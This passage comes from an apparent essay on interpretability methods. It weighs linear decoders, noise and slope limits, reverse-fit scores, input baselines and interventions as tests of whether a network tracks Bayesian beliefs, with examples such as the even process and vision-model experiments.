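The linear restriction can also reject a network that tracks the belief. The network that stores the bits u and w for the even process updates its belief perfectly, but the best linear decoder returns the same belief for all four states. Allowing any function with a limited slope would pass that network and still exclude the recorder. The recorder's states after six and seven 1s are less than 0.0008 apart but correspond to opposite beliefs, so a map would need a slope of about 1,300 there, and the required slope triples with each further 1.

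Limiting the map's slope is closely related to requiring that the belief survive noise. Neither restriction excludes the untrained recorder when the process has a short memory. For example, if each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 2/3, the belief depends only on the last symbol, which is 1 exactly when m is above 2/3. The recorder passes easily, because a slope of 6 is enough to map m to the belief and the belief can still be recovered after adding noise of 0.001.

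Both restrictions depend on the scale at which the network stores its state. A network could store the parity of a run in an activation that is either 0 or 0.0005, and multiply it by 10,000 before using it. Noise of 0.001 would destroy this information, but the network would work perfectly without noise. Trained networks can use codes of this kind. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes which symbol appeared, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. A researcher should therefore choose a noise level that doesn't change the network's outputs.

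### Surplus memory

Requiring the network to store only the belief would exclude the history recorder more directly. In the even process, the recorder has infinitely many states that map to A, so no reverse map can recover its state from the belief. But this requirement would also exclude the network that stores u and w, which keeps one unnecessary bit, and any network that does something else while tracking a belief. Meta-learners with extra memory would fail for the same reason.

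A less strict approach is to measure how much of the network's variation the target explains. Kutluozen and colleagues do this by fitting a linear map from the hidden quantities to the network's features. In networks with 1,024 units, the decoder worked almost perfectly whether or not the network was trained, but the reverse scores differed:

| Network | Share of feature variation explained by the two hidden numbers |
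|---|---|
| Untrained | about 0.2 |
| Trained, no penalty on large weights | 0.78 |
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 0.99 |

The reverse map therefore distinguishes the trained networks from the untrained one, which the decoder cannot do. It also gives two trained networks different scores, even though both allow perfect decoding. A low score may reflect the network's training as much as what it represents.

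Kutluozen and colleagues then tested vision models on generated scenes containing people and animals, with the figures' positions as the target. In DINOv3-B/16, positions explained 18 per cent of the variation in a summary vector, compared with 2 per cent in an untrained copy. When the researchers tuned the decoder's penalty, decoding scores for the trained and untrained networks differed by a factor of only about 1.4. Twelve position coordinates can't explain all the variation in a representation that varies in hundreds of directions, so the reverse scores should be compared with the highest score that any linear map from 12 quantities could achieve. On one set of scenes, DINOv3-B/16 reached 35 per cent of that maximum, and the untrained copies reached 5 per cent.

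The reverse score can fall as decoding improves. In the DINOv3 family, the decoding score rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while the reverse score fell from 0.257 to 0.169. On two other image collections, trained models had better decoding but lower reverse scores than untrained ones. The untrained features varied in only a few directions, which made a high reverse score easier to get.

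These experiments use single images, so they don't measure belief updates. Kutluozen and colleagues also warn that a high score doesn't show that the representation is linear, and that a network can score low while storing the target accurately along a curved surface. So a poor reverse fit is weak evidence that a network doesn't track beliefs, though a good one is useful evidence that its states contain little else.

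### What the input already contains

Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if no simple function of the raw input produces it. If a researcher uses linear maps to find the model in the network, linear maps on the input should fail to produce it. This condition is useful because data often contain more information than they seem to. Li and colleagues cite Floris Takens's theorem that measuring a single quantity at 2n + 1 successive moments usually gives enough information to reconstruct the full state of a smooth n-dimensional system, up to a smooth change of coordinates. A network that only stored those measurements would therefore contain that information without having computed anything from them.

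For the sequence in which symbols tend to repeat, the belief is a linear function of the last symbol, so the condition excludes the recorder's pass. In the even process, no weighted sum of recent symbols gives the hidden state in general, so if a linear map can recover the belief from a network's states, the network has done more than record its input.

The condition is too strict for some targets. The number of heads so far in a series of coin tosses is the sum of the inputs, so a linear function of the complete history gives it. Under this condition, the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on coin tosses would not have "learned" the counts. But a recurrent network receives one toss at a time, so it has to keep a running total even though the count is easy to calculate from the complete history.

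Comparing a long input with a short vector of activations is also a problem, because a linear map from the input may have far more adjustable weights. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the network with a random function that has the same input and output sizes, then fitting the same kind of map. If that map works too, the original result is not evidence of anything the network learned. Mikulik and colleagues used untrained networks for the same purpose, and in the bandit tasks these often did as well as the trained ones.

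### Overwriting the belief

A network may represent a belief that it never uses. Suppose a network for the even process stores two copies of its belief and calculates its output from only one. A researcher who reads the idle copy will find that all three conditions hold, because its values always match those of the copy in use. Only an intervention can distinguish the copies, since overwriting changes the network's predictions only for the copy in use.

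Li and colleagues call a world model causal if it determines some aspect of the output, and causally complete if it determines the whole output. They doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model in a system such as ChatGPT.

This restriction can fail a network that does use its belief. If a network switches to a second copy of the belief whenever the first looks wrong, changing either copy alone has little effect. In an agent, the belief may affect an action only several steps later, or only when the rewards change. A researcher who finds no immediate effect should change all the copies together and allow time for any effect to appear. Interventions also need a restricted map, given the results of Sutter and colleagues.

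### Why coordinates come back

The homomorphism test was originally attractive because it did not depend on the numbers a network uses for its states. Linear maps, limits on slope and noise levels all depend on those numbers, and researchers cannot avoid this by finding a better, coordinate-free restriction.

To see why, we can compare the history recorder with a second network that also keeps m but stores the current belief explicitly and updates it by Bayes' rule. In each network, different histories lead to different states, so we can match the two networks' reachable states one to one by history, and the matching preserves every update. If the networks also have the same output after every history, they are isomorphic, so a coordinate-free test of reachable states must pass both or fail both, even though only the second calculates a belief at every step.

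Suppose one network only records its history, m, while a second stores both m and the belief computed from it. If any map from network states to belief states is allowed, both networks pass the test. If the network's states must also be minimal, both fail, whatever coordinates are used. Telling the two apart requires something beyond the pattern of transitions. A linear map can read the stored belief from the second network but can't read a belief from the first. The stored belief also survives noise that makes a long history unreadable. A researcher can also overwrite the belief while leaving m unchanged, which puts the second network in a state that no history reaches.

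The network's design provides a reasonable choice of coordinates. Most layers begin by calculating weighted sums of the activations they receive, so a linear map reads information in a form that the next layer can use directly. Geiger and colleagues give a similar reason for starting with linear maps, though they expect some networks to require other kinds. Restricting the test to linear maps still allows some freedom in the coordinates, because an invertible linear change of coordinates doesn't alter the set of linear maps. Minimal linear machines have the same freedom. But a nonlinear re-encoding, such as the change from v to w, can alter the result.

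### Attributed beliefs and useful explanations

Some researchers, including Virgo and colleagues in the 2025 paper, accept a permissive test because they treat an agent's goals and beliefs as part of a stance that an observer can take towards it. The observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which set R to use. On this view, one machine can have several interpretations, and a doorstop can have one, without this being an objection to the test.

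The observer still cannot choose just any interpretation, because the system's dynamics determine which ones are consistent. Virgo and colleagues also distinguish trivial interpretations from informative ones. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue and affect where the detective looks next. Many systems fall in between, and the paper offers no measure of how trivial an interpretation is. A researcher who wants to know whether training gave a network beliefs needs such a measure, because the untrained network will often have an interpretation too.

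Geiger and colleagues reply differently to Sutter and colleagues' theorem. They are inclined to accept that a network implements any algorithm that some suitable map aligns with it, because the map shows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. They also write that Sutter and colleagues found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. That difficulty fits the result for the algorithm that scored about 50 per cent, but not the perfect scores on untrained language models.

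In their view, an implementation is explanatory when it predicts what the system will do in new circumstances. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures of faces show the same relation. If the child does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the answers, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Success with arrows would support the explanation, and failure would show that the child had learned something narrower. Sutter and colleagues' map for the language models fails this kind of test because it stopped working when the names changed.

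Geiger and colleagues also adopt three requirements for representation. The state must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent. The history recorder has trouble with the third requirement because its map assigns the correct belief to each history by definition, so the recorder can't be wrong about any of them. The tiger controller does misrepresent in the building where listening is less reliable. There, the same map gives it too confident a belief, which explains why it opens a door too soon.

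Whether the recorder meets the demand for prediction depends on its output. A map written as a formula can read the correct belief from m after histories of any length, so it would also pass a test on longer histories. But if the machine's output has nothing to do with the even process, a researcher learns nothing about what the machine will do from knowing that m corresponds to A. If someone attaches an output that calculates next-symbol probabilities, the same belief predicts the machine's behaviour exactly, even though the machine's updates have not changed.
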